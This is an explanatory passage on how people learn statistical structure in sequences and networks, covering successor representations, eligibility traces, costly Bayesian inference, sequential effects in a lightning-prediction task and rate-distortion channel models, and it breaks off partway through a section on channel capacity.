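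Entropy and divergence depend on different features of a network. For a given number of links, entropy is higher when a few nodes, called hubs, have many links and most have few. A random walk often passes through the hubs, where many different events can come next. When the researchers rewired the real networks but kept the number of links at each node, the entropy stayed the same but the divergence rose.

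The divergence is lower mainly because real networks contain many triangles, sets of three nodes that all link to one another. Kulkarni, David and colleagues (2023) explain why triangles help in *Information content of note transitions in the music of J. S. Bach*. If i leads to j and j leads to k, a learner who slips by one step records a link from i to k by mistake. If the network has that link, the mistake strengthens a correct expectation instead of creating a false one. In the modular network, triangles remove just over half of the extra surprise that rare slips would otherwise cause.

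Lynn and colleagues also generated artificial networks to see which structures combine high entropy with low divergence. Networks with hubs but no clusters had only high entropy, and those with clusters but no hubs had only low divergence. Only networks with both hubs and clusters matched the real ones. Lynn and Bassett ask whether human-made networks share these features because they help people learn and communicate.

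The calculations make this plausible but do not show that it happened. Texts stay on one topic for a while and friends introduce their friends to one another, so clusters would form even if nobody made memory errors. The results also provide little evidence about which learning process people use, because a network that suits the memory-error learner suits any learner who includes longer transitions but gives them less weight. Real networks kept their advantage at every value of η and when the researchers replaced the exponential weights on longer transitions with either of two other decreasing functions.

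Kulkarni and colleagues built networks from a wide range of Bach's works, including 186 chorales, and kept the direction of each transition. With η again at 0.80, the networks generally had higher entropy and lower divergence than random networks of the same size. They also had lower divergence than random networks with the same number of links into and out of each note. Chorales, short and fairly simple pieces for groups of singers, had the lowest entropy and the highest divergence. Preludes and toccatas had the lowest divergence. Both entropy and divergence fell when the researchers accounted for how often each transition occurred.

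Triangles may not fully explain this, because although pieces with more triangles tended to have lower divergence, the preludes contained fewer triangles than random networks with the same number of links at each note. The study's networks also leave out timbre and longer musical patterns. The researchers calculated what a listener with average errors would infer but did not test any listeners, so the study cannot show whether people find pieces with low divergence easier to learn.

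Lynn and colleagues themselves report that citation networks are an exception, with unusually low entropy if the walk can only go from a paper to the older papers it cites. In most networks, frequently visited nodes also have many outgoing links. This is hardly true of citation networks, because recent papers may cite many others but have had little time to be cited. The entropy is high again if the walk can follow citations in both directions, as readers do when they look up later papers that cite the one they are reading.

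The language networks are a more troubling exception when they include every word instead of only nouns. Their divergence is then about the same as in random networks that keep each word's number of links. In three of the seven texts, it was either higher than in the random networks or not significantly different. Sentences tend to alternate between words that carry meaning and grammatical words such as "the" and "of", which leaves few triangles. Lynn and colleagues defend the focus on nouns by citing other research that separates the two kinds of word. But readers and listeners meet every word in order, so the networks that best support the theory leave out much of what people have to predict.

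Language also develops differently from the other networks. As a piece of music goes on, or as a social or citation network grows, its divergence falls further below that of randomised versions. In the texts, this gap is widest about a tenth of the way through and then slowly shrinks, while entropy continues to rise further above that of the randomised versions.

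## Learning rules that produce the same pattern

Two research traditions reach the memory-error formula without balancing error against entropy. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act for reward, the formula's longer transitions are forecasts. In theories of association, they are a by-product of memory traces that fade gradually.

### The successor representation

The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of how often each event should occur from now on, with later occurrences discounted:

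M = I + γA + γ²A² + γ³A³ + … = (I − γA)^(−1)

The entry Mᵢⱼ is the expected number of visits to j, starting from i. The present event counts as a full visit, a visit one step later as γ, and a visit two steps later as γ². Suppose X always leads to Y, Y to Z, and Z back to X. If γ is 0.5, the row for X contains 8/7 for X, 4/7 for Y and 2/7 for Z.

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the entries are not yet probabilities. Multiplying M by A removes the present event and starts the count at the next step, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes each row add up to 1:

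(1 − γ)AM = (1 − γ)(A + γA² + γ²A³ + …) = (1 − γ)A(I − γA)^(−1)

This is the memory-error formula for Â, with γ in place of η = e^(−β). For X, the expectations are now 4/7 for Y, 2/7 for Z and 1/7 for X. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) start the count at the next step and call the rescaled table a successor model.

Lynn and colleagues noted the resemblance. Because the two formulas are identical, a learner with a successor representation makes the same predictions as their model for all three networks. With γ set to match their average fitted β of 0.30, each row of M sums to 3.9, which is roughly how many steps ahead the forecast extends.

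### Why an agent would store forecasts

An agent that seeks reward needs to know the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there, with later rewards discounted. If r lists the reward in each state, the values are

V = r + γAr + γ²A²r + … = Mr

In the three-event cycle, a reward of 7 points at Z makes X worth 2 points, Y worth 4 and Z worth 8. If the reward moves to Y, the agent multiplies the same M by the new rewards and gets 4 for X, 8 for Y and 2 for Z. An agent that has stored M can therefore revalue every state at once when rewards change, as *Reward Bases* points out.

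Reinforcement learning offers two older strategies. A model-free agent stores only the values, so it chooses quickly but must relearn them from experience when rewards change. A model-based agent stores the transitions A and rewards r and simulates outcomes, so it can adapt to any change but takes longer to choose. The successor representation falls between them. It adapts quickly to new rewards but is out of date when the transitions change, because M combines many steps of the old transitions.

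The successor representation thus also saves effort, but unlike the memory-error model, it does so by saving the agent time when it has to choose. M is no simpler to remember than A. In the modular network of fifteen nodes, M has 225 entries above zero and A has 60. M exactly represents expectations about the whole future, and it looks blurred only when an experimenter compares it with next-step probabilities.

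### The revaluation experiments

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested whether people store forecasts of this kind. In their first experiment, 58 people each played twenty games. As Carvalho and colleagues describe the design, participants first learned two sequences of three states. One went from state 1 through state 3 to state 5, which paid $10, and the other went from state 2 through state 4 to state 6, which paid $1. Participants came to prefer state 1 as a starting point.

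In the next phase, every sequence began at the middle state, so participants never saw states 1 and 2. In some games, the two final rewards swapped places (reward revaluation). In others, the rewards stayed in place, but state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5 (transition revaluation). Both changes made state 2 the better start. The experimenters then asked participants which start they preferred.

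A model-free learner keeps preferring state 1 after both reward revaluation and transition revaluation, because neither changes the value it has stored for that state. A model-based learner switches its preference in both cases. A learner with a successor representation switches after reward revaluation, but after transition revaluation it wrongly keeps preferring state 1, because it still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5.

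Participants changed their preferences more after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation (p < 0.01), and took longer to answer after transition revaluation (p < 0.05). But they still changed their preferences far more after transition revaluation than in control games where nothing had changed (p < 0.001). A pure successor representation predicts no change after transition revaluation, so Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine stored forecasts with some model-based simulation.

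The second experiment gives good evidence against a simpler explanation, that people learn new rewards more easily than new transitions. Participants chose their own route through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, called policy revaluation, only the rewards changed, making a room that participants had learned to avoid worth visiting. A successor representation learned from someone's own choices gives little weight to rooms that person avoids, so it should fail here as well. Participants did about as badly as after transition revaluation, and significantly worse than after ordinary reward revaluation.

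The partial success after transition revaluation may not require simulation. Carvalho and colleagues discuss a model by Geerts and colleagues in which the learner also tracks how uncertain each forecast is and which forecasts tend to be wrong together. Once it has learned that its forecasts for states 1 and 3 tend to be wrong together, it corrects its forecast for state 1 when state 3 starts leading somewhere new.

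Navigation experiments provide further support. De Cothi and colleagues had humans and rats find a hidden goal in a ten-by-ten maze, then blocked off different parts of it in 25 successive layouts. Carvalho and colleagues report that both species behaved more like an agent with a successor representation than like a model-free or model-based one. In both lines of research, people chose routes or starting points to obtain rewards. Participants in the key-pressing experiments had no choices to make, so it is less obvious why they would use long-run forecasts.

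### Learning the table step by step

One way to learn these forecasts is temporal-difference learning. It uses the rearranged formula, Â = (1 − γ)A + γAÂ. After a step from i to j, the learner moves row i of Â a fraction α of the way towards a target:

target for row i = (1 − γ) × (1 for j, 0 for every other event) + γ × (row j of Â)

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the target and the current row. The learner uses one forecast to correct another, which researchers call bootstrapping.

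The other way is to keep an eligibility trace for each event. In the simplest version, an event adds 1 to its own trace when it occurs, and every trace shrinks by the factor γ at each step. When a new event arrives, its association with each earlier event grows by the earlier event's trace. Dividing each association by the total for its row turns the associations into probabilities.

The table shows both rules over four steps of the cycle, starting from zero, with γ and α both at 0.5. Each arrow shows which association changes, and each number is its new strength.

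| Step | Bootstrapping | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | X→Y 0.25 | X→Y 1 |
| Y to Z | Y→Z 0.25 | Y→Z 1, X→Z 0.5 |
| Z to X | Z→X 0.25, Z→Y 0.0625 | Z→X 1, Y→X 0.5, X→X 0.25 |
| X to Y | X→Y 0.375, X→Z 0.0625 | X→Y 2.125, Z→Y 0.5, Y→Y 0.25 |

The trace learner links X to Z as soon as Z arrives, because X's trace is still at 0.5. The bootstrapping learner must return to X and step to Y again before it can pass Y's prediction of Z back to X. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, use this delay to look for each rule in people's reaction times.

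Bootstrapping is sometimes faster, however. On the third step, the bootstrapping learner links Z to Y before Y has occurred after Z, because it has seen Z lead to X and already expects Y after X. The trace learner makes this link only when Y occurs. If the cycle continues long enough, both learners reach the same expectations for what follows X: 4/7 for Y, 2/7 for Z and 1/7 for X.

A more general rule, TD(λ), combines the two methods. At each step, it calculates the bootstrapping error and uses it to correct every event that still has a trace. Each trace is multiplied by γλ_T per step. When λ_T is 0, only the latest event has a trace, so the rule is pure bootstrapping. When λ_T is 1, the forecasts used in the corrections almost cancel out. If i leads to j and j leads to k, the first step adds γ times j's forecast to the correction for i. The second step subtracts j's forecast multiplied by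 i's trace, which is now γ, so it removes the same amount. The record that j and then k followed i remains, with weights of 1 and γ.

In a network of fifteen events, bootstrapping needs fifteen errors at every step, one for each event the learner might have expected. Dopamine neurons appear to signal errors in predicting reward, but a reward error is a single number. *Human Behavior is Best Predicted by a Novel Successor Representation Learning Rule* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2024) therefore proposes a rule that replaces the borrowed forecast with zero. The rule reaches the same long-run forecasts, and each connection needs only information about the two events it joins.

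The objection to bootstrapping is inconclusive. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Stalnaker and colleagues, who could use the activity of a group of dopamine neurons, but not of single neurons, to identify which reward an animal had received. A group might therefore carry many errors at once. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) also see an advantage in the successor representation's ability to build on temporal-difference learning, since the brain circuits for flexible planning seem to overlap with those for simple reward learning.

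### Memory slips as a trace

The memory-error counting rule has the same form as the trace rule. In that model, Bₜ(i) is the share of a point that event i receives when the next event arrives. With exponential memory errors, it changes from one step to the next as follows:

Bₜ(i) = ηBₜ₋₁(i) + (1 − η) if event t was i, and ηBₜ₋₁(i) otherwise

This is an eligibility trace that shrinks by a factor of η at each step, but each occurrence adds 1 − η instead of 1. In the cycle, where η is 0.5, every tally in the memory-error model is therefore half the corresponding number in the trace column. Dividing by the row total removes the difference, so the two learners have the same expectations after every event.

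The two rules agree because they count the same pairs of events, even though a memory slip concerns the past and a forecast concerns the future. If Z occurs two steps after X, a learner can record this as "X came two steps before Z" or "Z comes two steps after X", and the table is the same either way.

A small difference remains if a person recalls only one event at a time. Someone who mistakes X for the predecessor of Z gives X all the credit and Y none, whereas a trace rule credits both at once. The two estimates are the same on average, but recalling one event at a time makes the estimate noisier, especially early on. Kahn and colleagues therefore say the memory-error model matches a trace rule "at least in expectation".

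The accounts differ more in how they explain the discount. In the memory-error model, η results from weighing accuracy against complexity, so it should fall when accuracy becomes more valuable. For an agent that plans, γ reflects how much distant consequences matter, so it should be higher in tasks that require looking further ahead. In a theory of traces, the factor may only reflect how long a chemical change at a synapse lasts.

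Wientjes and Holroyd (2024), in *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior*, offer some evidence that the discount helps people plan. They turned the modular network into a virtual museum with fifteen rooms in three wings, and 120 participants earned small rewards by finding requested paintings. A successor representation predicted response times better than either a model with perfect information about the rooms or one with information only about the wings. People whose fitted discount factors made the wings stand out more also earned more and reconstructed the layout of the rooms more accurately. But more attentive participants might do better on all of these measures, and the wings-only model best predicted which way people chose to go.

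In the key-pressing tasks, the best preparation for the next stimulus depends only on next-step probabilities. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that people may carry over a forecasting habit that is useful elsewhere, or may prepare several movements in advance. People respond faster when they can see a few upcoming cues at once, probably because they prepare more than one action.

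### Associations that fade

Theories of association don't involve planning either. In Hebbian learning, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. Benjamin and colleagues simulated a network in which the neurons for a sound can keep firing after it ends, with a probability that falls exponentially. Each new sound therefore becomes linked to several earlier ones, most strongly to the one just before it. Over streams of 50,000 sounds, the network's expectations correlated above 0.99 with those of the memory-error formula at the same β.

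The learning rule that Kahn and colleagues proposed in 2024 is also Hebbian, so a Hebbian account and a successor representation can both be correct. The successor representation describes what a person has learned, and Hebbian learning is one way to learn it.

Psychologists had already used a fading trace to explain how people recall lists. In free-recall experiments, participants study a list and then name the items in any order. They remember the latest items best, and after recalling one item they tend to recall its neighbours. The temporal context model of Howard and Kahana explains both tendencies with a slowly changing record of recent experience, c:

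cₜ₊₁ = (1 − ω)cₜ + ω × (1 for the present event, 0 for every other event)

The drift rate ω sets how quickly new events replace old ones in c. When an item appears, its association with each earlier item grows in proportion to that item's weight in c. If ω equals 1 − η, these weights are exactly the shares Bₜ(i) in the memory-error model. Lynn and colleagues treat a link between X and Z as a mistake about which event came last. In the temporal context model, the same link is a normal part of remembering that X and Z occurred close together. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* explains that the decay rate of c also determines how far ahead the learned associations reach.

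Gershman and colleagues later replaced the model's Hebbian rule with one based on temporal-difference error, so that the model learned a successor representation. Kahn and colleagues point out that the two versions give the same result the first time an item appears but different results when it repeats. Repeats are common in the network experiments with fifteen stimuli, where each stimulus appears about a hundred times.

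The revised model also predicts that seeing an item's context again should strengthen memory for the item, even if the item does not reappear. Smith and colleagues tested this with groups of three images or three words, in which the first two served as context for the third. According to Carvalho and colleagues, participants recognised the third item better when its context had appeared repeatedly, although they had seen the item only once. The effect disappeared when contexts did not generally predict what followed. These results favour forecasts over pure association, at least for recognition memory, because a rule that only links items presented close together does not readily explain them.

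Simple recency requires even less learning. In Kahn and colleagues' version, the expectation of each event rises when it occurs and fades afterwards, whatever event came before it. The learner again keeps the record c, but uses it directly as a forecast instead of linking it to the next event. Such a learner slows down at cluster boundaries without learning any transitions, so the reaction-time experiments had to control for recency.

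Recency explains some findings better than others. It predicts that people will most expect an immediate repeat, which the modular network never allows. It also cannot easily explain why Benjamin and colleagues' listeners preferred some short sequences to others after the stream had ended, because those judgements depended on which sounds went together. Relying on recency need not be irrational, though, because, as Kahn and colleagues observe, recent events outside the laboratory are often a good guide to what will happen next.

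### Does the fading need a reason?

A fading trace could explain the blurred expectations without the brain having to balance accuracy against complexity. If a neuron's activity loses the same proportion of its strength in every interval, the weights on earlier events fall exponentially. Benjamin and colleagues discuss an earlier Hebbian proposal that combines one-step and two-step transitions without reference to an optimum. Its proponents argued that this one mechanism could explain results that other researchers had explained with several different models.

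Resource-rational theorists can reply that this leaves the rate of fading unexplained. Kahn and colleagues note that neurons in the cortex seem to have a wide range of decay times. If fast and slow traces are both available, a theory should explain why people's expectations reflect one rate rather than another. Lynn and colleagues stress that the exponential form follows directly from their assumption about limited resources.

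That reply is weaker than it looks, because ordinary decay also produces an exponential, so the shape of the curve does not favour either model. The memory-error model does not predict the rate either. Lynn and colleagues estimate β from reaction times, just as a trace theorist would estimate a decay constant. Their model does add a reason for β to change, but this gives it an advantage over a plain trace model only if β rises when accuracy matters more and falls when memory is under greater strain.

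People may also blur transitions for a reason other than saving mental effort. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that blurring speeds up learning, because a person can expect plausible transitions before hearing them. After a short exposure, a blurred estimate may be closer to the truth than an accurate count, which gives a probability of zero to anything that has not happened yet. This advantage should disappear with experience. By the end of 1,500 trials in the modular network, a learner that counts accurately has a typical error of about 0.04, whereas a learner with a β of 0.30 underestimates the probabilities of real transitions by between 0.07 and 0.14. By then, that much blurring no longer improves accuracy, unless people expect the network to change.

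## Bayesian beliefs distorted by a cost

Memory slips, forecasts and traces all distort expectations by linking events that did not directly follow each other. In another resource-rational theory, people keep the events in their correct order but are limited in the belief they can draw from them. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, assume that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to account for new evidence. In their model, holding the exact result uses scarce mental resources, so people settle for a similar belief that uses fewer.

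The paper's example is a coin with an unknown probability q of landing heads. A belief about the coin is a distribution over the possible values of q. If someone starts with no opinion and sees 7 heads in 10 flips, Bayes' rule gives a belief proportional to q⁷(1 − q)³, which peaks at 0.7 but leaves 0.6 and 0.8 quite plausible. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the belief still peaks at 0.7 but is about a ninth as wide.

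Let P be the belief that Bayes' rule recommends after the latest flip, and P̂ the belief that the person actually keeps. P̂ minimises

L = D(P̂‖P) + λC(P̂)

where D is the KL divergence, C is the cost of holding a belief and λ is the cost weight. When λ is 0, the person keeps the exact Bayesian belief. Otherwise the distorted belief becomes the starting point for the next flip, so small distortions can build up.

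### When precision is costly

One possible cost is the negative entropy of the belief, ∫P̂ ln P̂, which is high when the belief is precise and lowest when every value of q seems equally likely. The biological argument for this cost is that a more precise belief may need more neurons or more activity from each.

With this cost, the loss is (1 + λ)∫P̂ ln P̂ − ∫P̂ ln P. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one value of q to another cannot help, so (1 + λ) ln P̂(q) − ln P(q) must be the same for every q. This gives

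P̂(q) ∝ P(q)^(1/(1 + λ))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The power flattens the belief. If λ is 0.1 and Bayes' rule makes one value of q ten times as likely as another, the person treats it as only about eight times as likely.

The flattening happens again after every flip and weakens all the evidence already in the belief. A new flip counts as 0.91 of an observation when it arrives, 0.83 after the next flip and 0.75 after the one after that. A flip followed by k others has a weight of (1/(1 + λ))^(k + 1). Over a long sequence these weights add up to 1/λ, so a person with a λ of 0.1 is never more certain than someone who gives full weight to ten flips. The latest ten flips account for 61% of the total weight.

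Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The person's faded tallies average 7 heads and 3 tails. The expected probability of heads is the heads tally plus 1, divided by the total plus 2, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. One more head raises the estimate to 0.69, and one more tail lowers it to 0.61. For someone whose beliefs are not distorted by a cost and who has already seen 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the next flip changes the estimate by less than 0.001.

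The person's estimate therefore keeps fluctuating, however many flips they see. It also averages 0.67 instead of 0.70, because their open-minded prior never loses its influence. Even after an endless run of heads, the estimate would not rise above 0.92. When λ is 1 or more, memory is so short that a single flip of a fair coin can always reverse the person's view of which side it favours.

### When unpredictability is costly

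The other cost depends on the world that the person believes in. It is the average, over the belief, of the entropy of the next flip:

C(P̂) = ∫H(q)P̂(q) dq, where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

A person can be very sure that a coin is fair and still pay a high cost, because a fair coin is as unpredictable as a coin can be. Minimising the loss in the same way as before gives P̂(q) ∝ P(q)e^(−λH(q)) after one flip. After t flips, the belief is

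P̂(q) ∝ P*(q)e^(−tλH(q))

where P* is the belief of someone who has used Bayes' rule without any cost throughout. With λ at 0.1, a single flip makes a q of 0.9 only 4% more likely relative to 0.5 than the evidence warrants. After 100 flips, the same distortion has grown to a factor of 40. An ordinary prior preference for predictable coins would enter the calculation once, and the evidence would eventually overwhelm it. The penalty grows as fast as the evidence does, so the bias is permanent.

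If the true probability of heads is p, the belief narrows around the value of q that satisfies

q − p = λq(1 − q) ln[q/(1 − q)]

For the 70% coin, this value is 0.72 when λ is 0.1 and 0.90 when λ is 1. The person ends up certain that the coin is more predictable than it is. The two costs thus have opposite effects on the long-run estimate:

| Cost | Estimate at λ = 0.1 | Estimate at λ = 1 | Does it settle? |
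|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Precision | 0.67 on average | 0.57 on average | No, it typically strays by 0.08 or 0.09 |
| Unpredictability | 0.72 | 0.90 | Yes |

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues cite evidence of both biases. In some studies of risky decisions, people treat probabilities as less extreme than they are, but when they learn about risks from experience, they tend to underestimate how likely rare events are.

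When the model penalizes unpredictability and λ is above 1, a person may spend most of an experiment convinced that a fair coin is heavily biased. The belief then has two possible peaks, at 0.10 and 0.90 when λ is 2, and it jumps from one to the other whenever the lead changes between heads and tails. Lead changes are surprisingly rare, and on average one side is ahead for 82% of the sequence, however long the sequence is.

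The reason for this cost is less obvious than for the precision cost. If the brain represents an environment by simulating what might happen in it, a less predictable environment requires more simulations. If it compresses sequences, a less predictable sequence takes longer to describe. In the decision letter on *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, an anonymous referee objected that even if unpredictable events increase neural activity, the brain does not necessarily try to minimise it. The researchers replied that both costs rest on assumptions about neural activity rather than on a detailed model of how the brain stores beliefs.

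### Fading evidence and misdated events

The memory-error model and the precision cost both lead to weights that fall exponentially. In the memory-error model, the weight depends on how far apart two events were. A pair of events three steps apart counts for less than a pair one step apart, whether the person saw them a minute or an hour ago. The resulting estimate is stable, but it describes the wrong network. Under the precision cost, each event is linked only to the one just before it, and the weight depends on how long ago the person saw it. This gives an estimate of the right network that is unstable and pulled towards equal probabilities.

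This difference matters for the network experiments because neither fading nor accurate counting predicts that long violations in the ring will surprise people more than short ones, or that an unheard transition will seem familiar because it fits a cluster. The difference is smaller at cluster boundaries. If the walk left a boundary node only a few steps ago and is already back, it is especially likely to have stayed in the cluster, so tallies that give recent steps more weight would also favour steps within clusters.

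### Predicting lightning

The precision cost is better suited to explaining sequential effects, in which people's predictions or reaction times depend on recent events that carry no information about the next one. Researchers have studied these effects since the 1950s, mostly with two equally likely events. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira, 2024) tested a much wider range of probabilities because its two costs predict different patterns across that range.

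Participants predicted which of two rods lightning would strike next. They had one second to choose and then saw the result. Each of the ten blocks represented a different town, where the probability of a strike on a given rod was fixed at a multiple of 0.05 between 0.05 and 0.95. Participants first watched 200 strikes and then predicted another 200. Nobody told them how the locations were determined. Correct predictions earned energy for an on-screen battery instead of money. Twenty people took part, and the analysis covers the 19 who finished.

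The best strategy is to predict the more likely location every time. People predicted it more often than lightning struck it, but not every time. When location A had a probability of 0.55, they predicted it 60% of the time. Their predictions also depended on the latest strikes, although each strike was independent of the others. At every probability, they predicted A more often when lightning had just struck A than when it had struck the other location, B. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues call this an attractive effect. An effect is repulsive if a strike on A makes people less likely to predict A later.

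The researchers isolated the effect of an earlier strike by comparing sequences that differed only in that strike. The table shows how many of the 19 probabilities gave a significant result (p < 0.05, uncorrected for multiple tests in the last three rows) and what the models predict. The precision-cost model in the table learns transition probabilities, and the unpredictability-cost model tracks patterns long enough to include the earlier strike.

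| Sequences compared | Effect of the earliest strike | Significant results | Precision-cost model | Unpredictability-cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B | Attractive | 19 | Attractive | Attractive |
| AA, against BA | Attractive | 13 | Attractive | Attractive |
| AAA, against BAA | Attractive | 7 | Attractive | Attractive |
| ABA, against BBA | Repulsive | 8 | Repulsive if A's probability is below about 0.8 | Attractive |

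The last row is the most informative. Someone who only tracks how often each location is struck should predict A more often after ABA than after BBA, because ABA contains an extra A. But after ABA, someone who tracks transitions has just seen A lead to B, so they lean towards B now that lightning has struck A again. BBA contains no such example. If the strike before ABA was also on A, the person has recently seen A lead to A as well, which favours predicting A. This helps explain why the model's repulsive effect disappears when A is very common.

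Learning transition probabilities under an unpredictability cost also produces sequential effects, in this case because the person comes to believe in a dependence between successive outcomes that does not exist. If A is common, outcomes seem more predictable on average when A is especially likely to follow A, even if this makes outcomes after B, which are rarer, less predictable. But this belief is stable, and it makes every sequential effect attractive, meaning that seeing an outcome makes the person expect it more strongly next time.

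### A split verdict

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues fitted eight models to each participant. Each model combined one of the two costs with one of four assumptions about how many previous strikes, from none to three, affect the next. The models had two free parameters. One was λ, which was fairly consistent within a person. The other, κ, controlled how belief led to choice. A person who thinks A has probability p predicts it with probability

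p^κ / (p^κ + (1 − p)^κ)

When κ is 1, the person chooses A with the same probability they give it, and as κ grows, they choose the more likely location more consistently. At a typical fitted value of 2.8, someone who gives A a probability of 0.67 predicts it about 87% of the time. The model needs this parameter because imprecise beliefs and random choices can both keep people from always picking the more likely location.

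Models with an unpredictability cost fitted 60% of participants best, and models with a precision cost fitted the other 40% best. With so few participants, this is weak evidence about which cost is more common. The researchers estimated a 78% chance that the unpredictability cost describes more people in the general population. They found stronger evidence that people look for dependence between successive events. Models that include this dependence fitted 65% of participants best, with an estimated 98% chance that they describe most people.

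Combining the two costs in one model did not improve the fit much. After a penalty for the extra parameter, the combined model fitted worse for 68% of participants, and for half of the rest its advantage was slight. Many participants also tended to repeat their previous choice, but accounting for this did not change the best-fitting cost for 84% of them.

None of the unpredictability-cost models produces the repulsive effect, yet it appeared even among the participants whom those models fitted best, where it was significant at five probabilities. The researchers therefore favour a precision cost on learning transitions. A model can fit well overall by matching how often people choose each location, which affects every trial, while missing a smaller effect that reveals more about how they learn.

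This conclusion rests on one pattern in pooled data from 19 people. Fewer of the many comparisons remained significant after correction, though those that fell short mostly pointed in the same direction. The favoured model also wrongly predicts that the attractive effect of the most recent strike will be strongest at extreme probabilities. Under the model, a person who rarely sees B has little recent evidence about what follows it and falls back towards equal expectations. In the pooled data, the effect was strongest near 0.5. A precision-cost model that ignores transitions can match this pattern when κ is 2.8, but it cannot produce the repulsive effect.

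### Do people expect the world to change?

Evidence can also fade because it goes out of date. If the probability of a strike sometimes changes without warning, an ideal observer should rely mainly on recent strikes. People who are used to a changing world might do the same in an experiment where the probability stays fixed.

*Sequential effects*, by Yu and Cohen, developed this explanation using reaction times from a task in which people told a small "o" from a large "O". Their ideal observer believes that the chance of a repetition usually stays the same from one trial to the next but is sometimes replaced by a new one. Its predictions are close to those of a simple exponential average of past trials. In the data, the influence of past trials shrank by a factor of about 0.57 with each trial, which implies that people expected a change about once every four trials. A precision cost with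 a λ of about 0.75 would produce the same factor, so the rate of fading does not show which explanation is right.

Yu and Cohen also found that sequential effects were as strong in the second half of the session as in the first. If observers believed that the probabilities were fixed, the effects should have weakened as evidence accumulated. The finding therefore rules out simple Bayesian learning about a stable world, but the effects would persist under either a belief in change or a precision cost.

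Prat-Carrabin and colleagues object that the changing-world account does not explain why people fail to notice that nothing is changing. When probabilities change, people can learn how often this happens and adjust, so they should also be able to learn that it never does. Yet in the lightning task, the sequential effects looked much the same in the first and second halves of the prediction trials. Yu and Cohen's answer is that such learning is slow. In their simulation, a learner that adjusted its assumed rate of change needed about 50,000 trials to discover that a sequence was completely random, and participants saw only 400 strikes in each town. However, the simulation used a fair sequence, and stability may be easier to recognise when one location is struck 95% of the time.

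A training experiment shows that people's assumptions about the world do affect these biases. In *Learning Patterns in Noise* (Schüür, Tam and Maloney, 2013), 25 people pressed a left or right key to match the position of a target that was equally likely to repeat or switch sides. They then trained on sequences in which the chance of a repetition changed on 18% of trials, with a warning each time. The new values tended to favour repetitions for one group and switches for the other. Before training, people responded faster to switches. When they returned to the original task, the group whose training favoured repetitions responded slightly faster to repetitions, while the other group still responded faster to switches (p = 0.012 for the interaction).

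The experiment shows that people carry over what they have learned about which patterns are likely. Evidence that fades within a few trials cannot explain an influence from a training session that has already ended. But the experiment does not show that believing in change causes sequential effects, because both groups trained in a changing world. A precision-cost model could include this carry-over if beliefs faded towards a learned default instead of equal probabilities.

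The repulsive effect favours the precision cost over the unpredictability cost, but it is not conclusive either, because a person who believes that transition probabilities keep changing would also rely on recent transitions and show the same effect. Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene (2016), in *Human Inferences about Sequences*, compared a fading count of transitions with full Bayesian inference about a changing world. In one data set on the brain's response to unexpected tones, the fading count explained 77% of the variation and the Bayesian model 75%. They concluded that their data could not distinguish between the two.

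Prat-Carrabin and colleagues cite a theorem that any set of choices is optimal for someone with suitable prior beliefs. A theorist can therefore always explain people's choices by a mistaken belief instead of a cost. Only experiments that vary the conditions can show which explanation generalises better.

In a reply published with the reviews of *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, the researchers accept that their precision-cost model makes the same predictions in the lightning task as existing models with fading counts. To distinguish the models, they suggest showing people all the observations at once. A person who discounts old evidence because the world might have changed would then have no reason to discount any of it, and should reach the correct belief. If precision is costly, the belief should still be less precise than the evidence allows.

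One of the data sets Meyniel and colleagues used comes close to this design. People saw whole sequences of 21 symbols and rated how random they looked. The sequences they rated most random switched between the two symbols slightly more often than chance, which a fading count of transitions also predicts. But people may read each sequence from left to right, and the model predicts a weaker form of the same bias even when evidence fades slowly.

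## Expectation through a channel of limited capacity

A penalty on the precision of a belief, like the one Prat-Carrabin and colleagues propose, applies to any confident belief, even one that never changes. Channel models instead penalize how much a person's internal state depends on what happens in the world. A belief that stays the same whatever happens carries no information, so it incurs no penalty, however confident it is.

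The word "channel" comes from communications engineering, where it means a link, such as a telephone line, that carries signals imperfectly. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest average error that such a link can achieve with a given number of bits. Psychologists and economists have applied the theory to memory, choice and forecasting.

### The best code for the bits available

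Let x be the state of the world and z the internal state that represents it. A code, p(z|x), is the probability of each internal state given each state of the world, and d(x,z) is the error, or distortion, of representing x as z. The best code minimises

β × Σ p(x)p(z|x)d(x,z) + I(X;Z), where I(X;Z) = Σ p(x)p(z|x) ln[p(z|x)/p(z)]

The first sum is the average error. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between the world and the internal state, and p(z) is how often the person is in state z overall.

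At the minimum, moving a little probability from one internal state to another for the same x cannot help, so βd(x,z) + ln[p(z|x)/p(z)] must be the same for every z that the person uses. This gives

p(z|x) ∝ p(z)e^(−βd(x,z))

The exponential also appeared in the memory-error model, where the error was the lag. The new factor, p(z), gives more weight to internal states the person is often in.

In this formula, one unit of error counts as much as β natural units of information (nats). A bit is 0.69 nats, so an extra bit is worth using only if it reduces error by at least 0.69/β units. A theorist can instead fix the number of bits. The best codes are then the same as those for the β at which a person would choose that many bits.

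Suppose event A occurs 80% of the time and event B 20%, and a person must remember which one happened. Each mistake counts as one unit of error.

| β | Price of a bit, in errors | Bits stored | Error rate | A remembered as B | B remembered as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 or less | 0.50 or more | 0 | 20% | Never | Always |
| 2.20 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 10% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 4.60 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 1% | 0.2% | 4% |
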